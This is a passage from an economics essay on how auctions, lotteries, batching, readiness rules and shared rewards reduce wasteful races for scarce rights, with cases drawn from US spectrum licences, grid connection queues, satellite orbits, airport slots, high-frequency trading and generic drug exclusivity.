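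The FCC asked for the power to hold auctions, but Congress allowed only lotteries. Hazlett thinks this was because an auction would have set a precedent that the value of a licence belonged to the Treasury, which was dangerous for broadcasters who had received theirs for free. The FCC held hearings for the 30 markets it licensed first and then, between 1984 and 1989, gave out the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery.

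Each citizen could apply once in each market, and applicants had to prove they could finance, build and run a telephone company. Businesses known as application mills were soon selling that proof ready-made, and thousands of new telephone companies appeared on paper. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each licence, and a warehouse where it stored them collapsed. As with the engineering drawings, the requirement made applying more expensive without separating real operators from speculators.

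In 1993 Hazlett and another economist, Robert Michaels, estimated that applicants had wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on these lotteries, or $1,250 to $2,500 for each application. By 1990 American mobile telephone licences were worth about $90 billion. Even excluding the large cities, where licences were awarded through hearings, applicants spent only a small part of what the licences turned out to be worth. The simple lottery model, in which people keep applying until their total spending equals the value of the prizes, greatly overstates the waste. One reason may be the limit of one application per market. Another is that hardly anyone foresaw how valuable the licences would become, as their prices rose almost continuously from 1985 to 1990.

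After the draw, many winners who had never meant to run a telephone company quickly resold their licences to companies that did, sometimes for millions of dollars. That money was a windfall for the winners rather than waste, but the deals themselves used up resources. Companies that wanted national networks had to buy licences market by market, and in 1992 the FCC estimated that brokers' fees had probably exceeded $1 billion. Reselling the licences may therefore have cost as much as entering the lottery. This was partly a result of the FCC's decision to split the country into 734 pieces, since companies would have needed to combine licences under any allocation rule. Customers also lost out, because national networks took longer to appear than in Europe.

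### Selling the licences

The economist Ronald Coase proposed auctions in 1959. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was "all a big joke". Congress agreed in 1993, when the government was trying to reduce its deficit and the auction bill left out radio and television stations. On 25 July 1994 the FCC began selling ten national paging licences, which raised $617 million after five days and 47 rounds of bidding. By the end of 2008 it had held 73 auctions, sold 27,484 licences and collected $52.6 billion.

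In an auction of this kind, the price rises until only one bidder is still willing to pay. If the best company would earn 100 from a licence and the next best would earn 90, the winner pays just over 90 and keeps nearly 10. Registering first or sending in more forms doesn't help. The licence is still worth 100 to the winner, but the public receives the 90 that rivals might have spent on speed or on applications.

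Auction revenue can also replace taxes, most of which discourage some useful activity. Hazlett and colleagues estimate that the auctions produced about $17 billion in gains this way, using a rule of thumb that each dollar of tax causes 33 cents of harm. The estimate assumes that the government kept taxes lower as a result, and nobody has measured whether it did.

Auctions also got licences to real operators sooner. Sprint won licences in 29 of 51 regions in the auction that ran from December 1994 to March 1995, and began offering service before the end of 1995. Mobile companies' average revenue per minute, a rough measure of price, fell from over 50 cents before that auction to 6.4 cents in 2007. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the technology improved. The new licences also added competitors to markets that had only two companies, as they would have under any allocation rule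 that gave them to new competitors.

Bidders found ways to avoid competing on price. A company could bid $36,000,326 to tell its rivals that it wanted licence number 326, or punish a rival for competing elsewhere by bidding on a licence the rival wanted. The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a list of amounts, and in 2008 it began hiding bidders' identities. Hazlett and colleagues consider such flaws fixable and small compared with the gains from auctions.

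Broadcasters kept their exemption. In 1996 Congress reserved a new set of digital television licences for existing stations at no charge, although estimates of the licences' value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. Lobbying over these free licences continued, as politicians and station owners bargained over what the public would get in return, such as educational programmes for children and free airtime for presidential candidates.

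### Market power and holding caps

An auction gives a licence to whoever will pay the most, and sometimes a company will pay the most to avoid competition. Suppose one company earns 300 in a town where it is the only mobile operator. If a second company gets a licence, competition will lower prices and each will earn 100. The newcomer will bid up to 100. The existing operator will bid up to 200, since it would lose that much if the newcomer won. It will buy the licence for a little over 100, even if it never uses the licence, and customers will keep paying the monopoly price.

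High bids can therefore be a bad sign. Rules that favour a monopoly make licences more valuable but leave the public worse off. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, object to calling auctions successes when they raised a lot of money, as in Germany and Britain, and fiascos when they raised little, as in Switzerland and the Netherlands. Auction revenue is also much smaller than the benefit to customers. By one estimate, Americans gain more than $150 billion a year from mobile service beyond what they pay for it, nearly three times what the FCC raised from all its auctions up to 2008.

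A holding cap limits how much of a scarce resource one owner may have. From 1994 to 2003, the FCC capped how much spectrum a mobile company could hold in any one area. In the example, a cap would keep the existing operator from bidding. The newcomer would win, probably for much less than 100, and customers would gain more from lower prices than the Treasury would lose.

Caps also have drawbacks. The 1906 land sale in Oklahoma ran under the homestead laws, and buyers could not accumulate farms. The government left about 8,200 acres unsold because the only people who had bid on them had already won other tracts. Similarly, a mobile company with many customers may need more spectrum than a cap allows. A cap on holdings in each area also doesn't stop a company from dominating by owning licences in many areas. Regulators also have to check who owns each company, because an owner can set up a second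 company to hold what the first cannot.

### Deep pockets and help for small bidders

Before Congress changed its mind, the influential congressman John Dingell objected that only the richest bidders would win an auction. People would make the same objection to any auction of permits for AI compute. Hazlett and colleagues reply that if a small company can't borrow the money to bid, lenders probably regard it as a bad risk. That is often true of an established business with a record that lenders can check, but it is less convincing for the poor but capable farmer who couldn't find $337 in 1906, or for a new company whose plans only its founders understand.

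Congress told the FCC to make sure that small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups could win some licences. The agency dropped the preferences based on sex and race after a Supreme Court ruling in 1995 but kept the others. It reserved some licences for small bidders and gave some of these bidders discounts. Hazlett and colleagues describe one discount that counted a company's bid of 100 as 140.

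Such a discount can help a small company that wants to run a network, but a small company that doesn't can also profit from it by reselling the licence. Suppose a large company would pay up to 130 for a licence. A small bidder can win by offering 93, which counts as just over 130, and then sell the licence to the large company for up to 130. If two small bidders had this plan, they would bid against each other until the winner paid nearly 130, and the discount would be worth nothing to them. Requiring the winner to repay the discount if it soon sells to a larger company removes the profit from this kind of resale, but still allows sales that both sides want for other reasons.

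The FCC's loans caused more trouble than its discounts. In a 1996 auction reserved for small companies, winners could pay over ten years, with only interest due at first. They were charged about 6.5 percent interest, when borrowing elsewhere would have cost about 14 percent. A company could therefore make a very high bid, wait to see whether the licences rose in value, and go bankrupt if they didn't. After discounts, winning bids were more than twice those in the previous year's auction for similar licences.

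Many of the winners could not pay. GWI bid about $1.1 billion, and a bankruptcy court let it settle for $200 million. NextWave, the largest winner, bid $4.8 billion but paid $1.6 billion, most of it in 2004, and returned some of its licences. Most of the spectrum from this auction and a similar one in 1997 did not reach working mobile companies until 2004 or 2005.

Hazlett and colleagues estimate that the delay cost at least $65 billion, mainly because a shortage of spectrum kept prices high for customers. The FCC's loans to winning bidders seem a better explanation for this loss than auctions in general. Sprint and others had bought their licences a year earlier with their own money, and Sprint was in business within months. The FCC has since stopped lending to winning bidders. Hazlett and colleagues admit that anyone who does blame auctions in general could conclude that the whole reform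 did more harm than good.

### Idle licences and build-out duties

A solvent owner may also leave a licence unused. It may be blocking a competitor, like the operator who bids 200, or waiting for a better price. It may also be waiting because nobody wants the service yet, which is a good reason. Regulators can't easily tell these motives apart.

A build-out duty requires the owner to put the licence to use by a certain date or lose it. For the large mobile licences it sold in 1995, the FCC required owners to offer service to a third of the people in their area within five years and two-thirds within ten. The duty makes it more expensive to hold a licence just to block rivals, because the owner has to build a network it did not want. It also discourages speculators, unless they can sell before the first deadline.

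Oklahoma's three-year residence rule was an early duty of the same kind, and federal land policy shows that such duties can be unreliable. Poulos cites national figures showing that settlers began about 604,000 homestead claims from 1910 to 1919, and only 64 percent of claims led to ownership. Some settlers ran out of money. Others had filed on behalf of timber and mining companies that wanted to strip the land rather than farm it. The rule returned abandoned plots to the government, but sometimes only after someone had cut down the trees.

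A build-out duty can also make owners start too early. If free to choose, a buyer of the 100-unit claim would wait until year 5. If the title required a start by year 3, the buyer would lose 40 over two bad years and would therefore bid 40 less at the auction, so the public would receive 40 less.

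## Can a queue be run so that joining early earns nothing?

An auctioneer has to know what is for sale, which was easy with radio licences. But nobody knows what it will cost to connect a new wind farm to the electricity grid until engineers have studied the local power lines, and the cost depends on which other plants connect nearby. Grid operators therefore make developers queue for a study. American and British operators long served these queues in order of arrival, and both queues filled with far more proposed plants than anyone would build. Since 2023 both countries have changed their rules to reduce the advantage of applying early, but they haven't eliminated it.

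### Why people queue for what they may not want

A place in a queue is an option, because the holder may go ahead later but doesn't have to. Suppose a place costs 2, and a proposed solar farm has a one in ten chance of earning 50, depending on connection costs, planning permission and whether anyone will buy the electricity. The place is worth 5 on average, so the developer should take it, even though nine out of ten such farms will never be built. If the wait is several years, the developer should also join before looking for land or customers, and apply at several sites to see which is cheapest to connect.

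The option was worth more near the front of the queue because American engineers used to study connection requests one at a time, assuming that the plants ahead would be built. If a power line had room for only one more plant, applying a day sooner could save a developer 40, because the first in the queue could connect cheaply while the next might have to pay 40 for an upgrade.

Speculative entries also delayed everyone behind them, because engineers sometimes had to redo their studies when a plant dropped out. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), a yearly survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that developers had withdrawn 77 percent of the capacity they asked to connect between 2000 and 2019. Only 13 percent was running by the end of 2024. The typical plant completed in 2024 took 55 months from application to operation, up from 22 months in 2008. Not every withdrawn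 application was speculative, since some developers failed to get permits or faced high upgrade costs. Longer waits gave everyone another reason to apply early, which made the queue longer still.

### How the American reform works

In July 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 2023, which replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served" for requests to connect to the grid. More than 10,000 requests were waiting at the end of 2022, and according to FERC's *Explainer interconnection final rule*, grid operators had delivered 68 percent of that year's studies late.

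Each grid operator now opens a 45-day request window. According to Jenner & Block's *FERC Order No. 2023*, every request received before the window closes has the same priority. This is batching, which treats everyone who arrives within a set window as having arrived together.

Developers must also meet a readiness requirement, which means showing proof of progress, such as land, money or permits, to take or keep a place in a queue. They need rights to 90 percent of the land for their plant when they apply. They pay a $5,000 fee, which LexBlog describes as non-refundable, and a study deposit of $55,000 to $250,000, according to K&L Gates' *Order No 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023). A separate "commercial readiness" deposit is due before each study.

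Engineers then have 150 days to study all the plants in the window together. They divide the cost of each upgrade according to how much each plant adds to the need for it. If two plants add equally to the need for the upgrade costing 40, each pays 20, no matter which applied first.

When plants share the cost of an upgrade, one withdrawal can cause others. Suppose four plants share the upgrade and each can afford to pay 12. If one leaves, the other three owe more than 13 each, so they leave too. FERC therefore makes developers commit more as the work proceeds. By the later stages, the readiness deposit is a rising percentage of the developer's upgrade costs, and the developer must have rights to all the land for its plant. A developer that withdraws pays a penalty if its withdrawal significantly raises costs or causes delays for others.

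A withdrawal penalty discourages weak projects more than strong ones. With a penalty of 4, the solar farm with one chance in ten would lose 3.6 in penalties on average, on top of the 2 it paid for its place. That total of 5.6 would exceed its expected earnings of 5. A farm with six chances in ten would lose only 1.6 in penalties on average. Raising the entry fee by 4 instead would cost both farms the same amount. But according to FERC's *Explainer interconnection final rule 2023-A*, developers pay no penalty if their withdrawal has no significant effect on others in the group, so some can still join and withdraw cheaply.

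FERC had also proposed tests of readiness that did not depend on a deposit, but it dropped them after objections, according to Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023’s Implications for Interconnection Reform*. Developers therefore now show readiness mainly through land and money, which favours those who can afford to rent fields and tie up cash for years. FERC later softened the rule by accepting surety bonds, in which an insurer guarantees the deposit for a fee.

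Applying first within a window now earns nothing. But each group still has priority over later groups, and only one developer can lease the best field beside a substation. Developers therefore have a reason to race for leases before the window opens.

### What happened to the American queue

The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, about twice the capacity of all American power plants. It has shrunk every year since, according to Berkeley Lab figures published in July 2026 and summarised by the American Public Power Association. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, which collects the lab's data, covers the first half of 2026.

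| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity waiting at the end of the period | 2,290 GW | 2,061 GW | 1,919 GW |
| Capacity withdrawn | over 700 GW | over 750 GW | 245 GW |
| Typical time before withdrawal | 40 months | 35 months | 21 months |
| Typical time from application to operation | 4.6 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

The clearest improvement is that developers now withdraw sooner, which spares others some repeated studies. The typical time before withdrawal fell to 21 months, even though the 2026 figures include 353 requests from 2022 and 2023 that the grid operator PJM removed in May. Their owners had not reapplied under the new rules.

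The waiting times are weaker evidence because a plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in about 2021, before FERC issued the order. Withdrawal rates have the same problem. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, all of it under the old rules. Berkeley Lab considers it too early to fully understand the order's effects.

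The withdrawals also had other causes. In July 2025 Congress brought forward the end of tax credits for renewable energy. S&P Global (2026) cites this and a surge in proposals for gas plants as the two main reasons why renewables' share of the queue fell.

Queue size can be misleading, as it is for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that PJM's queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog. When it held its first window under the new rules, 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity qualified, despite the deposits and leases required. Much of this was probably demand that had built up during the pause, which means part of the fall came from keeping new projects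 out.

Texas reduced the value of an early place differently. Its main grid operator, ERCOT, is outside FERC's authority and connects plants without requiring upgrades to the wider network, so developers have no upgrade bill to avoid by joining early. When lines are full, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less. Since 2010, requests in Texas have taken about 23 months on average to reach a connection agreement, compared with 35 months for the most similar service elsewhere. However, existing plants can lose sales when new ones crowd onto the same line. Despite the faster connections, the queue grew from 245 GW in 2023 to 421 GW in June 2026, partly because data centres increased the demand for electricity.

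### Britain reorders its queue

Britain went further by reordering places that developers already held. The National Energy System Operator (NESO, 2025) reports that the queue had grown tenfold in five years to more than 700 GW, about four times what the country needs in 2030. NESO first checked whether each project was ready, such as whether it had land rights or planning permission. It then compared the ready projects with the government's 2030 and 2035 targets for each technology, which for some technologies were set by region.

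Projects that passed both tests were due a firm offer with a connection date. The rest could keep a provisional place without a date and apply again. On 8 December 2025 NESO announced that 283 GW of projects had passed.

Hardly any projects formally failed the readiness test. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) uses NESO's data to explain why 554.8 GW had no firm date. That figure is larger than the fall in the headline queue, so the two must count projects differently.

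| Reason for having no firm date | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Developer chose a provisional place | 205.7 GW |
| Developer did not apply for a firm date | 127.3 GW |
| Ready, but above the government's targets | 217.3 GW |
| Failed the readiness test | 4.5 GW |

Some developers in the first two groups presumably knew they would fail, so the test may have removed far more than 4.5 GW. NESO's published results do not include the developers' reasons.

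The order in which projects had joined the queue still mattered when too many were ready. NESO's *Delivery pipeline outcomes* (2025) reports that 35.9 GW of ready solar projects lost out to projects that had applied earlier. The last successful solar developer had signed its agreement in September 2021 in one region and in June 2025 in another. For offshore wind, NESO instead favoured projects that were further along in development.

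The battery results show how a readiness rule can start a new race. NESO guaranteed places to "protected" projects, which included those with planning permission. Batteries can usually get permission faster than other plants, and ESS News reports that more of them won firm places than the government had expected. Protected batteries took 83 GW of places, 62 GW more than Britain needs by 2035, while another 153 GW were ready but got no firm place. In their open letter on the reform, the energy ministry (DESNZ) and the regulator (Ofgem) expect that a further 8 to 20 GW of batteries could qualify in the next window.

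A battery developer, Field, proposed a fee for holding a place in the queue for an oversubscribed technology. Green (2026), in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog*, reported in September that Ofgem was inclined to approve it. The refundable fee would start at £3,000 a megawatt and rise to £25,000, so the developer of a 100-megawatt battery would have to commit £300,000 at first, rising to £2.5 million. Like the American withdrawal penalty, the fee would cost little for a developer who expects to build, if those who build get it back.

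Nobody yet knows whether British plants will connect sooner. By June 2026, NESO had made offers to 713 of the 1,223 projects planned for 2030, according to Offshore Engineer's *Britain Offers Grid Connections to More Than 700 Projects* (2026). NESO was supposed to finish all its offers by September 2026, but the last are now due in March 2027. The National Audit Office found that the government, Ofgem and NESO were not yet tracking whether connections were getting faster. Faster connections also depend on building power lines, which reordering the queue does not do, and the National Audit Office found that 50 of 56 grid upgrades essential to the 2030 plan were likely to finish later than their ideal dates.

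### Who loses when places change hands

The biggest losers in Britain were developers who had followed the old rules and were ready to build, but used a technology the government already had enough of. They may have spent years paying for land, surveys and planning applications. NESO's *Connections Reform* promised that departing developers would get back the financial guarantees they had lodged, and FERC let American developers leave the queue without penalty during the transition. Neither measure covers what developers spent on the projects themselves.

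Some projects that were supposed to win also lost out. Ofgem reported in February 2026 that 210 of 340 projects with protected connection dates would get a different date or connection point. pv magazine's *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) quotes the head of a solar trade group, who said that some offers were wrong and some were millions of pounds higher than developers had expected.

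The case for reordering is that the old places let developers hold an option to build for free while everyone behind them waited. A developer who joined in 2019 with no land had done little to deserve priority over one who joined in 2023 and was ready to build. The case against it is that people invest more when their place is safe, as Colorado's settlers did once their water rights were secure. If developers expect the government to change its targets and reorder the queue again, they have less reason to speculate on places, but lenders also have less reason to finance real plants. Applying a new rule only to newcomers would keep existing places safe, but in Britain it would have left the newcomers behind 700 GW of old requests.

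### Paper satellites

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same point on the ground, which makes it useful for television and telephone links. Satellites that are too close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other. Governments therefore file plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and later filers must avoid interfering with earlier ones.

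For decades, filing for an orbital position cost almost nothing, so governments filed for many satellites that existed only on paper. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions. It kept six after operators objected, and offered to rent them out.

The ITU's members responded with readiness requirements. Governments now pay for filings, name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company, and have seven years to start using a position. Some operators met the deadline by moving an old satellite into a position briefly before moving it to the next. In 2012 the members agreed that a satellite had to stay in a position for 90 days to count, and in 2015 they began requiring operators to disclose whether the satellite had recently held another position.

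Fleets of satellites in lower orbits brought the problem back, because a single satellite could secure the rights for thousands. In 2019 the ITU's members set deployment milestones for the main frequency bands these fleets use. An operator must launch 10 percent of its fleet within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all within seven, or reduce its filing. These milestones make it harder to hold rights indefinitely for satellites that are never launched, but they do little to discourage filing. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. An operator that filed that year need not meet the first milestone until 2030, and a large operator can afford to launch early just to protect its claim.

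In plans agreed from 1977 onwards, the ITU's members reserved some orbital positions and frequencies for individual countries, including those that could not yet afford a satellite. A country gains nothing by hurrying, because nobody else can take its reserved position. But many of these positions have stayed empty for decades while operators crowded into other bands.

### Flying to keep a slot

At busy airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a certain time. At most of the world's busiest airports, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 percent of the time can keep it for the same season next year. This rule stops airlines from hoarding slots they never use, but it also preserves the advantage of those that arrived first, because newcomers can compete only for slots that others give up or that the airport adds. Airlines can sometimes buy slots,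 and in 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid about $75 million for a pair at London Heathrow.

A slot that valuable can be worth keeping even if the flights lose money. Suppose an airline has one slot a week for a 30-week season and expects the slot to be worth 2 million in future use. It must fly 24 times to keep the slot. If each flight loses 10,000, the airline loses 240,000 to protect 2 million, so it will fly even with no passengers. British Mediterranean Airways did this in 2006 and 2007, flying an empty airliner between Heathrow and Cardiff several times a week.

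During the pandemic, the European Union suspended the 80 percent rule, then brought it back with lower thresholds. Even so, Lufthansa said it would have to run 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to keep its slots. The European Commission disputed that the rules required these flights, because airlines could ask for exemptions.

In the example, a charge of 240,000 for the season would cost the airline the same as flying at a loss, but the public would receive the money and the airline would burn no fuel. The slot could still sit empty. The airline would give it up only if the charge exceeded what the slot was worth to it and a rival was willing to pay more.

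## Can trading, drug and fishing rules make a head start worthless?

A grid operator can treat all requests made within a 45-day window as simultaneous because a power plant takes years to build. Economists have proposed the same approach for stock exchanges, where traders win by millionths of a second. The US drug regulator adopted this approach after companies began camping outside its building. Fishery managers faced a similar race, but they slowed it with quotas instead of a window.

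### Why a microsecond is worth money

In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) report in a draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

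Traders pay for such small gains because most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and their computers handle messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose trader A has a standing offer to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.00 each. The fund follows the American stock market, and a price jump in Chicago shows that each share is now worth $100.10. A and another trader, B, see the jump at the same moment. A sends a message to cancel the offer, and B sends an order to accept it. If B's message arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) before A's, B pays $100,000 for shares worth $100,100, and A loses $100. If A's message arrives first, no trade takes place. Arriving five microseconds earlier is therefore worth $100 to either trader, although both have the same information.

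Buying the same equipment as everyone else doesn't protect A. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, a 2023 talk, Budish considers N equally fast trading firms. One has the outdated offer and the other N − 1 try to accept it, so the firm with the offer loses with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 50% with two firms and 90% with ten.

Firms that post offers cover these losses by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for it. If investors make λ trades a day at a cost of half the spread s each, and N firms each spend c a day on speed, then in the model new firms enter until N·c = λ·s/2. Everything investors pay through the spread goes into equipment, so the rent is completely dissipated, as in the race for the 100-unit claim.

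Budish and colleagues' data from 2005 to 2011 show that faster trading did not use up the opportunities for profit, but traders had to be much faster to capture them. The data cover two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. The draft puts the opportunity at about $75 million a year for this pair.

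### From a contest on speed to one on price

The 2015 published version proposes that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the messages that arrive during each interval and finds the single price at which the number of shares on offer matches the number people want to buy. Everyone who trades pays or receives that price.

In the example, A's cancellation and B's order would now almost always arrive in the same interval, so A would withdraw the offer before anyone could accept it. B's lead would matter only if the interval ended in the five microseconds between the two messages. An interval of a tenth of a second lasts 100,000 microseconds, so that would happen about one time in 20,000. In general, a lead of δ is worth δ/τ as much when the exchange trades in intervals of length τ.

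B might gain little even then. Suppose a third trader, C, is as fast as B. Both get their orders in before the interval ends, but A's cancellation comes too late. B and C each want 1,000 shares and A is offering only 1,000, so they bid against each other until the price is close to $100.10. A then sells for about what the shares are worth. On a continuous exchange, whichever of B and C was first would have paid $100.00.

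### How often traders race

Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they leave out the losers, whose orders arrive too late to change the exchange's list. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) therefore obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including its replies to traders who were too late. They counted a race when several traders tried to accept or cancel the same offers at almost the same time and some failed.

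| Measure, for shares in Britain's 100 largest companies unless noted | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Races per company per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms (all companies studied) | 82% |

The winners' profits came to about 0.005 percent of the value of all trading outside races, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They put the winners' yearly profits at about £60 million in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

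The global figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. It also estimates the prize, not what firms spent to win it. If firms are equally good at racing, the two should be about equal. But six firms won most of the races, and they may have kept part of the prize as profit, like the claimant who paid 12 a year instead of 20.

Even in this contest, chance decides some races. In about 4 percent, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

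### Who has tried batches and delays

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, though some have tried related ideas. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Because the delay is the same for everyone, it doesn't change who comes first, but it gives IEX time to update certain offers when prices change elsewhere, before a faster trader can accept them at the old price.

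Several European exchanges hold short auctions alongside continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that the European Union's market regulator found 99.9 percent of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. Such auctions can protect the people who use them, but they are a poor test of what would happen if a whole market traded in batches. In the United States, Cboe runs 100-millisecond auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* reports that volume in these auctions rose 109 percent in 2025, while the whole market grew 45 percent. Traders still have a reason to buy speed as long as most trading elsewhere is continuous.

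The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which matched orders in batches every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea. As Budish and colleagues' theory predicts, after the switch firms that posted offers in Taiwan lost more to traders who accepted outdated ones, and investors paid more to trade. In the least-traded third of the companies, other trading costs fell enough to cancel out the increase.

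Other studies of the same switch found benefits from continuous trading. Aldridge cites 2026 work by Lee and colleagues, which found that trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for large ones. The results may differ because Indriawan and colleagues studied only large companies, whose shares trade often enough for races to be common. Where few people trade, investors may gain more from not having to wait for the next auction than they lose to faster traders. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) also reports lower spreads and more trading in Taiwan after the switch, but the firm is a large trading company with a commercial interest in the question.

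None of these studies settles whether batches of a tenth of a second would work. Taiwan's batches were fifty times longer, so they probably gave investors more protection but made them wait longer. Taiwan also switched at the start of the pandemic, so Indriawan and colleagues needed the Korean comparison.

The main objection to batches is that nobody can trade between auctions, so prices take longer to reflect news. Aldridge describes a trade-off in which short intervals bring back some of the race and long ones leave prices out of date. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) adds that batches would need to last between five minutes and an hour to make markets noticeably steadier when someone places a large order. That weakens the claim that short batches would prevent crashes, but not the argument about speed.

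Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep continuous trading, because they earn more when people trade more. Indriawan and colleagues found that volume in Taiwan rose after the switch to continuous trading, probably because of the races. An exchange that ended the races would give up that income, while most of the savings would go to investors.

### Camping out for a drug application

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine. Since 1984, American law has rewarded companies for challenging the brand's patents. A company that applies to sell a generic can argue that a patent is invalid or doesn't cover its copy, and the first to do so can win 180 days during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve later challengers. For those six months, the first generic competes only with the brand, so its maker can charge much more than after other generics arrive.

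At first the FDA gave this reward only to companies that won in court after the brand sued them. Three qualified between 1984 and 1998. Then courts ruled that filing first was enough, and more than 60 applications earned the reward over roughly the next five years, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003). American patents later switched to deciding the winner by filing date too.

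For many new drugs, generic companies also knew the exact day the race would start, because the law lets them file a challenge once four years of the brand's initial five-year protection have passed. Applicants or their representatives began lining up outside an FDA building, and some camped there for more than three weeks. The property's owners eventually banned the queues because of worries about safety and liability.

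In July 2003 the FDA announced that everyone who filed a complete application on the first day would count as first and share the 180 days of exclusivity. It saw "no public health reason" to reward a company for beating another by minutes or seconds, and it preferred sharing to a lottery. Congress wrote the same definition into law that December, as Lietzan and Post explain in *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016).

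To see what changed, suppose a patent challenge costs 6 and a company that sells the only generic for 180 days earns 60. Two companies selling generics would earn 20 each, and five would earn 4 each, because competition lowers the price. If five companies are ready on the first day and one wins everything, each has a one in five chance of earning 60, which is worth 12. After paying for the challenge, each could spend up to 6 on a better place in the queue. If all five share, nobody gains by queuing early, and patients get lower prices sooner. But each company earns 4 on a challenge that cost 6, so companies that expect four rivals won't all take part.

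### What sharing left unsolved

Sharing ended the camping and the disputes over video footage of who had reached the door first. Companies could send their applications by post or courier. But a company that files one day late still gets no share, so every company has to be ready by the first day. A December 2025 FDA list of patent challenges shows five applications for generic versions of the HIV drug Triumeq on the first day, 14 August 2017. According to a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq, dozens of companies now often file on the first possible day.

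When the first day depends on an event that outsiders can't predict exactly, companies have to watch for it. For example, a brand-name drug company that gets a new patent must tell the FDA within 30 days. The FDA noted that generic companies prepared to file as soon as the brand-name company reported the patent, often exactly 30 days after it was issued.

The companies that share first place can also race each other later. The 180 days start for all of them when one begins selling. If the FDA approves a second company's drug 60 days after that, the second company gets only the remaining 120 days. The first to be approved has the market to itself for two months, even though both filed on the same day.

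A smaller and less certain prize may also mean fewer challenges. The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic companies, argues this in *Congress should preserve – not limit – 180-day generic exclusivity*. The argument matters most for drugs with modest sales, because a shared prize may not cover the cost of a challenge.

Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Patent challenge and generic entry*, model the American market and estimate that the 180 days of exclusivity are worth $5.7 million on average, while a challenge costs $6.04 million. In their model, 14.4 percent of generic applications challenge a patent with this reward, and 10.3 percent would without it. So if sharing the reward made it worthless, more than a quarter of challenges would disappear, but most would continue. That loss could be expensive for patients, because generics that challenged a patent reached the market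 seven years earlier on average than those that didn't. Some of that gap probably reflects which drugs companies chose to challenge.

Sharing also doesn't ensure that the winners sell anything. *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA* (Chahal, Patel and Shimer, 2021) covers generics that the FDA approved between 2010 and mid-2017. Of the 204 that had the 180-day right at approval, only half were on sale six months later, and about 70 percent after two years.

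One reason is that a brand can settle a patent lawsuit by agreeing with the generic company on a later date for the generic to go on sale. The 180 days don't start until someone sells the generic, so until then the agreement can also keep out every later challenger. Among all first generics that had challenged patents, 38 percent were on sale within six months of approval when the companies had settled, compared with 65 percent when a court had decided the case. Companies may settle when the brand's patent is strong, so the settlements probably don't explain the whole difference.

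Congress tried to prevent such delays in 2003 by making companies forfeit the right if they waited too long. But a company that hasn't started selling loses the right only after the later of two deadlines, and the second depends on a court ruling against the patent or the brand-name company withdrawing it. If the companies settle without such a ruling, the second deadline may never arrive unless another challenger wins in court. Sharing the right may help, since a brand-name company facing five first applicants has to reach an agreement with all of them. If even one starts selling, the 180 days begin for all five.

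### Fishing seasons of a few days

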